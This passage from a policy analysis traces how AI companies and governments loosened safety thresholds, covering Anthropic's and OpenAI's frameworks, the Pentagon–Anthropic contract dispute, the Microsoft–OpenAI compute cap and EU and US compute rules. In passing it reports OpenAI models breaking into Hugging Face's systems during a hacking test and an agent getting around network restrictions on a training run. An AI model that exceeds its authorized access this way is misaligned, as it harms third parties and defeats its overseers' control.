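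Suppose instead that growth would have slowed to threefold a year without help from AI, and that AI systems keep it at ninefold. They have doubled the rate of progress, since each year brings two threefold increases (3 × 3 = 9) rather than one, but Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold. The earlier wording left this case unclear. Anthropic wants the threshold to catch runaway acceleration, and argues that a steady trend gives less cause to expect it. It also admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The same definition now determines which models count as "highly capable", so narrowing it also narrows what remains of the promise to delay.

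### OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, included a threshold for persuasion. A model would reach the highest level if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, tracks three areas instead: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI's reason was that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing, arguing that although society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, this did not excuse OpenAI.

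The second version also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as overall risk does not increase, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's later one address the same concern but treat uncertainty differently. OpenAI's safeguards stay in place until a competitor releases something dangerous. Anthropic promises to delay only if it has good evidence about its competitors, so it has no obligation to delay when it can't tell what they are doing.

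OpenAI's condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks, though. Once one dangerous model is freely available, a second may add little risk, and a third even less, because people who want to misuse AI can already use the first. Every company could meet the condition in turn, even though the overall risk is much higher than before the first release.

A company can also loosen a rule by interpreting it narrowly. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that reaching this level should also have triggered safeguards against the model pursuing goals of its own. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act independently for long periods, an ability it had no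 robust way to test. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, thought the wording was clear. There was no one to settle the disagreement before the release.

The next revision began with an accident in July 2026, when a group of OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gave this incident as a reason for stronger safeguards during training. It also cited early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. The framework requires safeguards at that level even while a model is in development.

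OpenAI announced at the same time that it was rewriting the framework. It made a new monitoring system mandatory for its most capable training runs, adding about 20% to their computing costs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* says the bigger test is whether the rewritten framework makes the emergency measures permanent. Even so, this is the clearest case of justified revision in these histories, because OpenAI tightened its safeguards in response to an event that another company had detected and made public.

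### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

In December 2025, Google DeepMind and Meta still had conditions for halting development in their frameworks, according to METR. Meta wrote that if a model reached the critical risk threshold and the company could not reduce the risk, "we will stop development". The third version of Google DeepMind's framework also covered harmful manipulation and models that resist human control.

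Google had promised new tests whenever an update brought "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher reports that when Google was asked about new risk tests, it first pointed to its tests of the older model, then added that it had done further ones. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. The release suggests that Deep Think had already been running on a new model.

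xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set an unusually precise threshold in August 2025. It would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. One week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the rule did not apply to coding models. A later model scored 49%. An exact number made the first release easy to spot, but it also gave xAI an exact target to stay just under.

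### Two attempts to grade the frameworks

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (summer 2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts reviewed the evidence and concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous levels. Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" that had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

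| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

Anthropic's overall grade was the same as in the index's previous edition, although the company had dropped its pause pledge since then. The index measures a company's practices as a whole, so a grade can stay the same even when the company drops an important promise.

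Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator, and not every reviewer graded every area. Most of the evidence came from the companies, and the institute could not independently verify it. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its reviewers are known for the same concern.

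Those views don't make the finding wrong, and in Anthropic's case the texts confirm it. The case against OpenAI is less clear, because the 2025 clause only reserved an option to loosen. If the index is right about Meta, the company must have changed its position between December 2025, when METR quoted it, and 3 June 2026, when the institute stopped collecting evidence. Because of that cut-off, the grades also don't reflect anything the companies did after the Hugging Face incident.

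A separate assessment scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would score 54%, so the difficulty of the criteria doesn't fully explain the low scores.

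The grades cover companies' documents, not their behaviour. A company could follow a vague framework carefully or ignore a precise one, as xAI's coding model shows. Vague wording also makes it harder to detect when a company weakens its safety practices. If outsiders cannot predict from a framework what the company will do, the company can do less without revising the text.

### Whether one company should pause alone

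Anthropic defends version 3.0 by arguing that the total risk from all developers is what matters to society. It says that if a careful company stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. According to Semafor, one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

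Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gives another reason. According to Gallagher, he wrote that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", since crossing a threshold could have forced a ruinous slowdown. He does not think Anthropic gave in to that pressure. But a strict threshold can do harm if it makes a company less willing to find out how dangerous its models are. Anthropic had difficulty ruling out the AI research threshold, which shows how much room there was for judgement.

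A company that pauses alone reduces overall risk only if its own models would have added more risk than any it creates by letting less careful competitors take the lead. Anthropic gives no estimate of either risk in its policy. It also acknowledges there that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it dropped the pledge because of a forecast about its competitors.

In July 2024 two critics, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, argued that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". Because training a leading model costs billions of dollars, they expected that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate safety commitments that got in the way of returns. Anthropic dropped its pledge 19 months later. This doesn't prove that they were right about the cause, because a company that had sincerely changed its mind would have dropped it too.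 But Karnofsky's account of the pressure supports their explanation, and so does the timing, since a threshold was about to become expensive.

Some critics object more to the way Anthropic replaced its old policy than to the new policy itself. A commenter on Karnofsky's post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that if Anthropic had always meant its pledge to depend on what others did, it could have said so in 2023. Employees, customers and lawmakers may have trusted the company partly because the pledge had no such condition.

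Another problem is that any company that thinks it is more careful than its competitors can use Anthropic's argument. If they all do, none of them pauses, and each can give the others as its reason. By mid-2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of a general slowdown, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that all of these offers depended on companies in several countries stopping together, and that nobody had offered to go first.

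Gallagher, one of Anthropic's critics, agrees with the company that its original policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone. She wants governments to require outside standards for every developer, and Anthropic's own policy recommends that third parties oversee them all. They disagree about what a company owes the public until that happens.

### Pauses and withheld releases in 2026

In the second half of 2026, companies that had said they could not promise to pause unilaterally began to do so. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused two weeks of reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model learns by trial and error, and put its largest planned run on hold. It also paused much of its other work on Astra until that work met a tougher security standard. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026)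 that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI then restricted the release of GPT-6 Astra. A limited set of organizations got access first, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. In late September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around the network restrictions on a training run, the Press Trust of India reported. The same month, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorized to do.

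On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. It delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks, from November to January, and will wait 14 days before using any newly trained model to research future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the six-week delay as a precaution, not a response to a particular danger. He had set out the measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

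These decisions count against the simplest version of the critics' prediction, that companies will always put releases first. Investors were also more tolerant than Hermle and Leicht expected. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. One rise in a share price is weak evidence, particularly for a company that had been listed for eleven days and whose value had already fallen from $2 trillion to about $1.3 trillion.

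The pauses were also short. If training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year, a competitor's biggest run grows by roughly 6% in two weeks and 20% in six. The original pledge had no time limit, and during a year-long pause the competitor's biggest run would grow fivefold. A company might therefore accept a pause of a few weeks but be unwilling to risk one that lasts a year.

OpenAI's August pause came closest to the intended use of safety thresholds, because the company had evidence that a model might reach a level at which its framework required safeguards during development. None of Anthropic's promises to delay required its November pause, and the company can end it at any time. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, and sometimes does not. Outsiders cannot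 know in advance which it will do, and a published threshold was supposed to remove that uncertainty.

The rules may change again soon. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

### Competition without a counterparty

The repeated-demand pattern fits these histories poorly. Most of the thresholds fail the first of the five questions because no second party agreed to them. The promises made in Seoul and laws such as California's Senate Bill 53 come closest to supplying a second party. But Gallagher reports that shortly before Senate Bill 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate and much thinner document to comply with it, which left the detailed policy voluntary.

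The next two questions don't really apply, because without a second party there is no weaker side that could have made a concession. Investors and customers may have privately pressed for looser rules, but the companies themselves cite competitors, who gain from a looser threshold at Anthropic only if it makes their own easier to loosen. The answer to the fourth question is partly yes, since Anthropic loosened at least one rule in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, though it tightened others in the same years.

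Anthropic ended its pause pledge because of what it expected competitors to do, not because of leverage or new evidence about risk. On the fifth question, that counts as erosion, even if it was the best decision open to the company. Some of the technical changes are harder to classify because only Anthropic has seen most of the evidence behind them.

A veto would do little to stop companies from loosening safety thresholds because of competition, though it would help a weaker party if a stronger one were extracting the concessions. Anthropic's trustees could refuse to loosen a threshold, but the company would still face the same competitors. A rule that bound every developer at once would remove the reason for loosening thresholds.

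As with negotiated limits, a series of modest edits to a company's own thresholds can add up to a large change. Anthropic's change log compares each version of its policy with the one before, so the total change may not appear in any single entry. The July 2026 entry lists five adjustments to a policy that already lacked the 2023 pledge.

Anthropic faced a powerful counterparty in 2026, when the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of its models, but the dispute was over contract terms.

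## Limits written into contracts between unequal parties

Two contracts allow a more direct test of the repeated-demand pattern, because each bound two parties to a limit that one of them later wanted to loosen. In one, the US Defense Department pressed Anthropic to drop its restrictions on how the military could use Claude. Those restrictions do not cap training compute or set a level of capability at which Anthropic must stop, so the case is evidence only of what happens to agreed terms when a powerful customer wants to change them. The other contract, between Microsoft and OpenAI, did contain a compute cap.

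### The Pentagon's contract with Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, according to NBC News' *Anthropic offered Pentagon the ability to use AI systems for missile defense*. Anthropic's Claude was the only model on the military's classified systems, where it was available through Palantir, a data analytics company. Fortune (2026) reported that, under the contract, Anthropic ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human. It also banned "lethal" or "kinetic" uses.

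Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, took charge of its AI work in August 2025 and thought these terms too restrictive. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports his account of the talks, which he later gave on a podcast. For three months he presented the company with scenarios, such as a hypersonic missile that leaves 90 seconds to respond, or a swarm of drones attacking a base at night. Anthropic would offer an exception for each. Michael concluded that exceptions did not work, because he could not predict every use the military might have for AI over the next 20 years. He then insisted on "all lawful use".

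An anonymous source told NBC News that Anthropic agreed in December to let the government use its models for missile and cyber defence. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) cites people familiar with the administration who said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had suggested to the Pentagon that it check with the company during an attack. Anthropic called this "patently false" and said that every draft it proposed would have allowed missile defence.

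Michael says the Pentagon won particular uses one at a time and then asked for everything, which would fit the repeated-demand pattern. But The Washington Times (2026) dates the demand for "all lawful uses" to about September 2025, before the December offer. If that date is right, the Pentagon wanted the same thing throughout, and the exceptions did not satisfy it.

On either account, the exceptions did little to strengthen the Pentagon in Fearon's sense, because permission to use Claude against missiles did not give the Pentagon another model. But Michael used the growing list of exceptions as a reason to abolish the rule, since a rule that needs a new exception for every scenario looks badly drafted. By February, Anthropic was defending just two prohibited uses, which it could justify on principle.

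### The ultimatum

In a memo to senior officers on 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he wanted AI models "free from usage policy constraints". The same month, the military used Claude in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Pentagon claimed that an Anthropic executive raised concerns afterwards, which Anthropic denied, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026).

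Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5:01 pm that Friday to accept "all lawful uses". A senior official said that if Anthropic refused, the government would compel it to cooperate under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct companies in a national emergency. The government would also label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which would shut its products out of defence work.

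Two days later, Amodei (2026) refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential. In the same week, Anthropic published the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that dropped its unilateral pause pledge.

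The last disagreement was about data that companies collect on Americans, such as location records and browsing histories. The Decoder, drawing on the New York Times and the Atlantic, reports that Michael wanted permission to process this data in bulk. Anthropic offered to let the National Security Agency use its models on classified material gathered under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. In return it asked for a binding guarantee that unclassified commercial data on Americans would stay off-limits, but the Pentagon refused.

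On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation, which he formally issued on 3 March. The next day Michael emailed the company that "we are very close here" on wording, according to Axios' *How Anthropic's Pentagon deal could get revived* (2026). If he was right, the government had imposed a heavy penalty over a small remaining difference. One possible reason is that the Pentagon was negotiating with three other developers, who could ask for anything it conceded to Anthropic.

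### Who should decide what is lawful and what is safe

The government argued that Congress and the courts set the limits on military action, and that within those limits the military, not a contractor, should decide how to use its tools. Officials also thought it unworkable to argue with a supplier about individual operations, before or after the fact. "You can't lead tactical ops by exception," one told Albergotti. A commander who does not know whether a model will refuse an order has a real problem, even if the supplier means well.

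Amodei accepted much of this, writing that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions and that it was free to choose another contractor. He objected to surveillance because the law had not caught up with the technology. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and associations without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He also argued that current models were too unreliable to choose targets for weapons without a human. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on reliability, but that the department had not accepted.

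Tests could help settle the argument about weapons. If a model had identified targets more reliably than trained soldiers in trials designed by both sides, Anthropic would have had a good reason to loosen that restriction. No test can show whether the government should buy people's location histories. On that question, Albergotti cites an argument in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, that Congress should set the rules that a defense secretary and a chief executive were haggling over. The government has a stronger claim than a company to decide what the law should allow, but a supplier does not usually have to sell its product for every lawful purpose.

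### Two courts, two results

The government based its designation on two different laws, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts.

| | Federal court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| First ruling | 26 March: judge blocks the designation and the ban on federal use | 8 April: court declines to suspend the designation |
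| Latest ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation upheld, 2–1 |

In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record "slim" and found that it had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied the company due process. But she left the department free to choose a different AI supplier by lawful means, MeriTalk reported.

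ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the Washington court ruled for the Pentagon. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the designation depended on what the company does, whatever its motives. It reasoned that because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company might alter the model to block work the Pentagon considered authorised. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and forbid contractors to use it in their defence work, but does not bar other federal agencies from using it. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

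The majority's reasoning could matter for other limits. If a developer builds a safeguard into the model so that a customer can't ignore it, the customer also gains a reason to call the product unreliable.

### Why Anthropic could refuse, and what it cost

Anthropic could refuse partly because the contract was small for a company of its size. Amodei wrote that the company had already given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That is more than the Pentagon contract could have paid.

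The designation put much more at risk. As first announced, it barred every defence contractor from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. That could have included Amazon, whose cloud hosts Claude. Judge Lin blocked this version within a month, so Anthropic lost far less by refusing than the government had threatened. When the Washington court declined to suspend the designation in April, it described the danger to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm". Anthropic still listed its shares in November. A smaller company might have run out of money or customers before any judge ruled.

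Anthropic also had some leverage. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that Pentagon leaders were startled to realise how much they depended on Claude. The military had built Claude into its classified systems and faced something close to hold-up if Anthropic changed its terms. Trump gave the military six months to phase Claude out, while other agencies had to stop using it at once.

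This leverage was already shrinking when the ultimatum came. On 23 February, the day before Hegseth met Amodei, xAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its Grok model on classified networks for "any lawful use". OpenAI announced its own deal by the end of the week. The Pentagon was now better placed to go without a deal with Anthropic because it could expect to replace Claude, even if the replacement was worse at first. Albergotti had thought the government would probably force Anthropic to comply, but it excluded the company instead, which was practical because it had other suppliers.

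### How other developers dropped their bans

Rival suppliers were available because they had spent two years loosening their own rules. In January 2024 OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, though it kept a ban on developing weapons. That November Meta let American defence agencies and their contractors use its Llama models, despite its general ban on military use. In February 2025 Google deleted a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. By early 2026 OpenAI was offering a custom version of ChatGPT on the Pentagon's unclassified network, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Michael said that Google, OpenAI and xAI had all accepted his terms.

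The first three changes came before Michael took over the Pentagon's AI work, and like most changes to safety frameworks, they were unilateral. The companies edited their own policies, probably more because they hoped for government contracts and the political climate was changing than because of a series of demands. But each company that dropped its ban became a possible replacement for Claude, which reduced what Anthropic could insist on.

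Forecast International's *Defense Tech Enters a New Era* (2026) quotes the three red lines OpenAI listed for its Pentagon deal: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit". The first two look almost identical to the restrictions for which the government had just punished Anthropic. Michael's statement that OpenAI accepted "all lawful use" could still be true if the red lines forbid only what the law or the Pentagon's own rules already forbid. Otherwise, the Pentagon gave OpenAI much of what it had refused Anthropic, and the dispute with Anthropic was about something other than the wording.

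### The five questions applied to the Pentagon

The answer to the first of the five questions is clearly yes, because the limits were in a contract. On the second question, the Pentagon was the stronger party, but by less than its power to punish suggests, because it needed Claude in the short run. It became much stronger once it had other suppliers. The third and fourth answers depend on whose account is right. If Anthropic loosened its terms in December and the Pentagon then asked for more, both answers are yes. If the Pentagon had wanted "all lawful uses" since September, it made one large demand and never reduced it.

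The fifth answer is leverage. The government made a serious argument about who should decide, but in the end it relied on threats. It offered no new evidence that autonomous weapons had become reliable or that bulk surveillance had become less dangerous.

The case fits the beginning of the pattern fairly well, but Anthropic then refused to loosen its restrictions. One supplier's refusal protects the public only if the customer can't get the same thing elsewhere, and the Pentagon turned to suppliers with looser terms. Anthropic's restrictions stayed in its own policy but no longer applied to the Pentagon. The American demands on Iran had a similar result.

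### Microsoft's compute cap

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, and their agreement made Microsoft OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. The agreement also restricted Microsoft's work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*, report that Microsoft could not pursue AGI on its own or train models using more than a certain amount of compute. "For a company of our scale, that's a big limitation," Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told them.

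The size of the cap is not public. Goldman and Kahn give its unit as FLOPS, a measure of speed, but also say it approximates the total compute used in training, so the cap probably limited training compute. Its purpose was apparently commercial, since OpenAI was sharing its technology with a much larger company and did not want that company to become a rival.

The two companies changed these terms in October 2025. OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft (2025) announced in identical words that Microsoft "can now independently pursue AGI alone or in partnership with third parties". Until AGI was declared, compute thresholds would still apply if Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop it. They described these thresholds as "significantly larger" than the systems used to train leading models at the time.

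This replaced a general cap with a condition on using OpenAI's technology. Microsoft can avoid the condition by training models without that technology, although it might be hard to prove that engineers with years of access to OpenAI's methods had used none of them. Even where the condition applies, it would have no effect until training runs reached the threshold. If the threshold were ten times the largest training run of October 2025, and the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would reach it in about 17 months, by March 2027. If it were a hundred times that run, they would reach it in August 2028.

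### What each company received

The companies amended the agreement again in April 2026. The table shows the main gains on each side.

| | Microsoft | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Freedom to pursue AGI; rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even after AGI; an independent panel to check any claim of AGI; a promise by OpenAI to buy $250 billion of cloud services | Microsoft's support for turning OpenAI's business into a public benefit corporation; an end to Microsoft's right of first refusal on its computing contracts; permission to release some models openly and develop some products with others |
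| April 2026 | No more revenue-share payments to OpenAI; a licence that no longer depends on whether OpenAI reaches AGI | Freedom to sell all its products through any cloud provider; an end to Microsoft's exclusive licence; a cap on its revenue-share payments to Microsoft |

Before the October agreement, OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval for its restructuring and wanted to pay Microsoft a smaller share of its revenue, as The Decoder reported during the talks. Microsoft wanted longer rights to OpenAI's technology and an end to the "AGI clause", which would have cut off its access once OpenAI reached AGI. The October agreement gave Microsoft the longer rights but kept the clause, adding a panel to check claims of AGI. It also left OpenAI's revenue share in place. Six months later, OpenAI won a limit on its total payments, and Microsoft got rid of the clause.

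Both companies had kept asking for changes and making concessions in return. The April talks began because OpenAI planned to sell products through Amazon, which Microsoft feared would violate their contract, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. Microsoft had considered legal action. "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty," a person familiar with Microsoft's position said in The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026).

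Without access to the contract, it is unclear what happened to the remaining compute thresholds. The five terms that Microsoft (2026) listed in April do not mention them, so the amendment may have left them unchanged. But the thresholds were to apply until AGI was declared, and the companies seem to have abandoned the process for declaring it. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, concludes that the clause ended because OpenAI's payments now continue "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". The thresholds might have ended with the clause, or they might now have no clear end date.

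### An exchange between the companies

Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed on a compute limit. Microsoft was much larger, but size was a poor guide to bargaining power. OpenAI could not restructure smoothly without Microsoft's consent, while Microsoft depended on OpenAI for its best models and could have lost access to future ones. Each had already made concessions, and both kept making demands. They bargained over the higher compute limits, and neither justified them with evidence about risk.

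The case was an exchange, so it fits the repeated-demand pattern poorly. It was also not clearly erosion, because the cap had protected OpenAI's business and OpenAI received something in return for giving it up.

The exchange may still have made Microsoft stronger in later talks. Suleyman said it would take several years before his team was fully on the path to developing frontier models. If the team succeeds, Microsoft will need OpenAI less and can ask for better terms, as Fearon's model predicts. The April amendment came too soon to test this.

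OpenAI and Microsoft loosened a compute cap on Microsoft without involving anyone outside the two companies. OpenAI agreed because it wanted a new corporate structure and more freedom to choose its suppliers, and neither company had to show that larger Microsoft models would be safe. Governments that agreed a cap for safety reasons could make the same kind of trade if one of them offered lower tariffs or access to advanced chips in return for a higher limit.

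## Compute thresholds in law and limits on chip exports

Governments can change the compute thresholds in their own laws without negotiating a deal like the one between Microsoft and OpenAI. Since 2023 they have repealed some of these rules, postponed others and eased the consequences for models or chips that exceed a threshold. They have changed the thresholds themselves much less often.

### The EU's 10^25 threshold

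European governments argued over the EU's threshold before it became law. In November 2023, late in the negotiations on the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed that companies making general-purpose models regulate themselves. The final compromise kept legal duties for these companies and added stricter ones for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, which at the time probably meant GPT-4 and very few others.

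The threshold was still 10^25 in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a text that includes amendments up to 27 July 2026. The Commission must amend it by delegated act when necessary to "reflect the state of the art". A delegated act is secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or national governments object, normally within three months. The article mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as grounds for a change but doesn't specify a direction, so the Commission could raise or lower the threshold.

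Erben and colleagues wanted the threshold raised to 10^26. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that by April 2026 EU governments had also urged an update and tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months, but the Commission had not committed to a change. The amendments that took effect in July did not change the threshold.

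A developer can also seek relief for a single model. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the developer must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold, but it may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. It has to produce evidence about that particular model, so this route is closer to justified revision than a general increase in the threshold would be.

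The Commission has changed a less prominent threshold more easily. Its draft guidelines of April 2025 treated 10^22 FLOP as the sign of a general-purpose model, and the final version three months later raised the figure tenfold, to 10^23. But this change came during a consultation, before anyone had to comply with the lower figure.

### The Omnibus and its delays

News coverage of a weakened AI Act in 2026 was mostly about the Act's rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets a loan, not its compute threshold. The high-risk rules apply however much compute went into the model. They were postponed by the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025 (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, 2026).

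The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that duties for most high-risk uses moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Commission's main reason was that the technical standards for showing compliance were late.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, called for a two-year pause covering both high-risk uses and general-purpose models. They got most of the delay they wanted for high-risk uses but none for general-purpose models. The standards were verifiably late, which was evidence about companies' readiness but not evidence that the systems had become safer. The public lost 16 months of protection in the first group of cases.

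### The American threshold of 10^26

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to tell the federal government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. The Commerce Department could change both thresholds.

It never did. The Republican Party had promised in its 2024 platform to repeal the order, and President Trump revoked it on his first day in office in January 2025. The White House called the order's requirements unnecessarily burdensome. Less than a month later, xAI released Grok 3, the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10^26 FLOP. The federal rule therefore ended just as models were reaching its threshold, before anyone could learn from the reports whether 10^26 was too high or too low.

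California adopted the same threshold of 10^26 in Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. A year earlier he had vetoed a stricter bill that also used 10^26, arguing that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. The new law counts compute spent on fine-tuning and other later changes, which makes it harder to stay below the threshold by building on an existing model. Its most extensive duties, including publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million. Starting in January 2027, the state's technology department must recommend each year whether to update these definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

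| Rule | Trigger | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | In force, number unchanged |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations, plus $500 million in revenue for the fullest duties | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations, plus $500 million in revenue | Takes effect in January 2027 |

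### New York's RAISE Act before and after signature

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it, and the amendments became law in 2026.

| | As passed in June 2025 | After the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Those that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models | Those with annual revenue above $500 million |
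| Releasing a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | No such ban |
| Largest fine | $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat offence | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat offence |

The amendments kept the 10^26 figure, but their change to the ban mattered much more than a modest increase in the figure would have. As passed, the law required developers to hold back a model that reached a safety threshold. The amended law instead requires them to publish information and report incidents. The revenue test also exempts a start-up that has raised billions from investors and trained a very large model but has little revenue yet.

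Hochul said that the final law would create a common standard with California. Technology companies and investors had lobbied hard against the bill, and a political fund backed by some of them had announced that it would campaign against its sponsor, Alex Bores. Eight days before Hochul announced that she had signed the bill, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. All of these probably influenced the final law. A single national standard is a reasonable aim, but legislators could have matched California's definitions and kept the higher fines.

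### Performance limits on chips

American export controls restrict compute at an earlier stage, by limiting which chips other countries can buy. Their main purpose is to keep the United States ahead of China, particularly in military technology. A looser limit can therefore fail to serve that purpose without making any particular model less safe.

The controls use a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

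In October 2022 the United States began requiring a licence to sell China chips that had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800, which matched the computing speed of an existing chip but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. A year later, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, dropped the connection test and added one for performance per unit of chip area.

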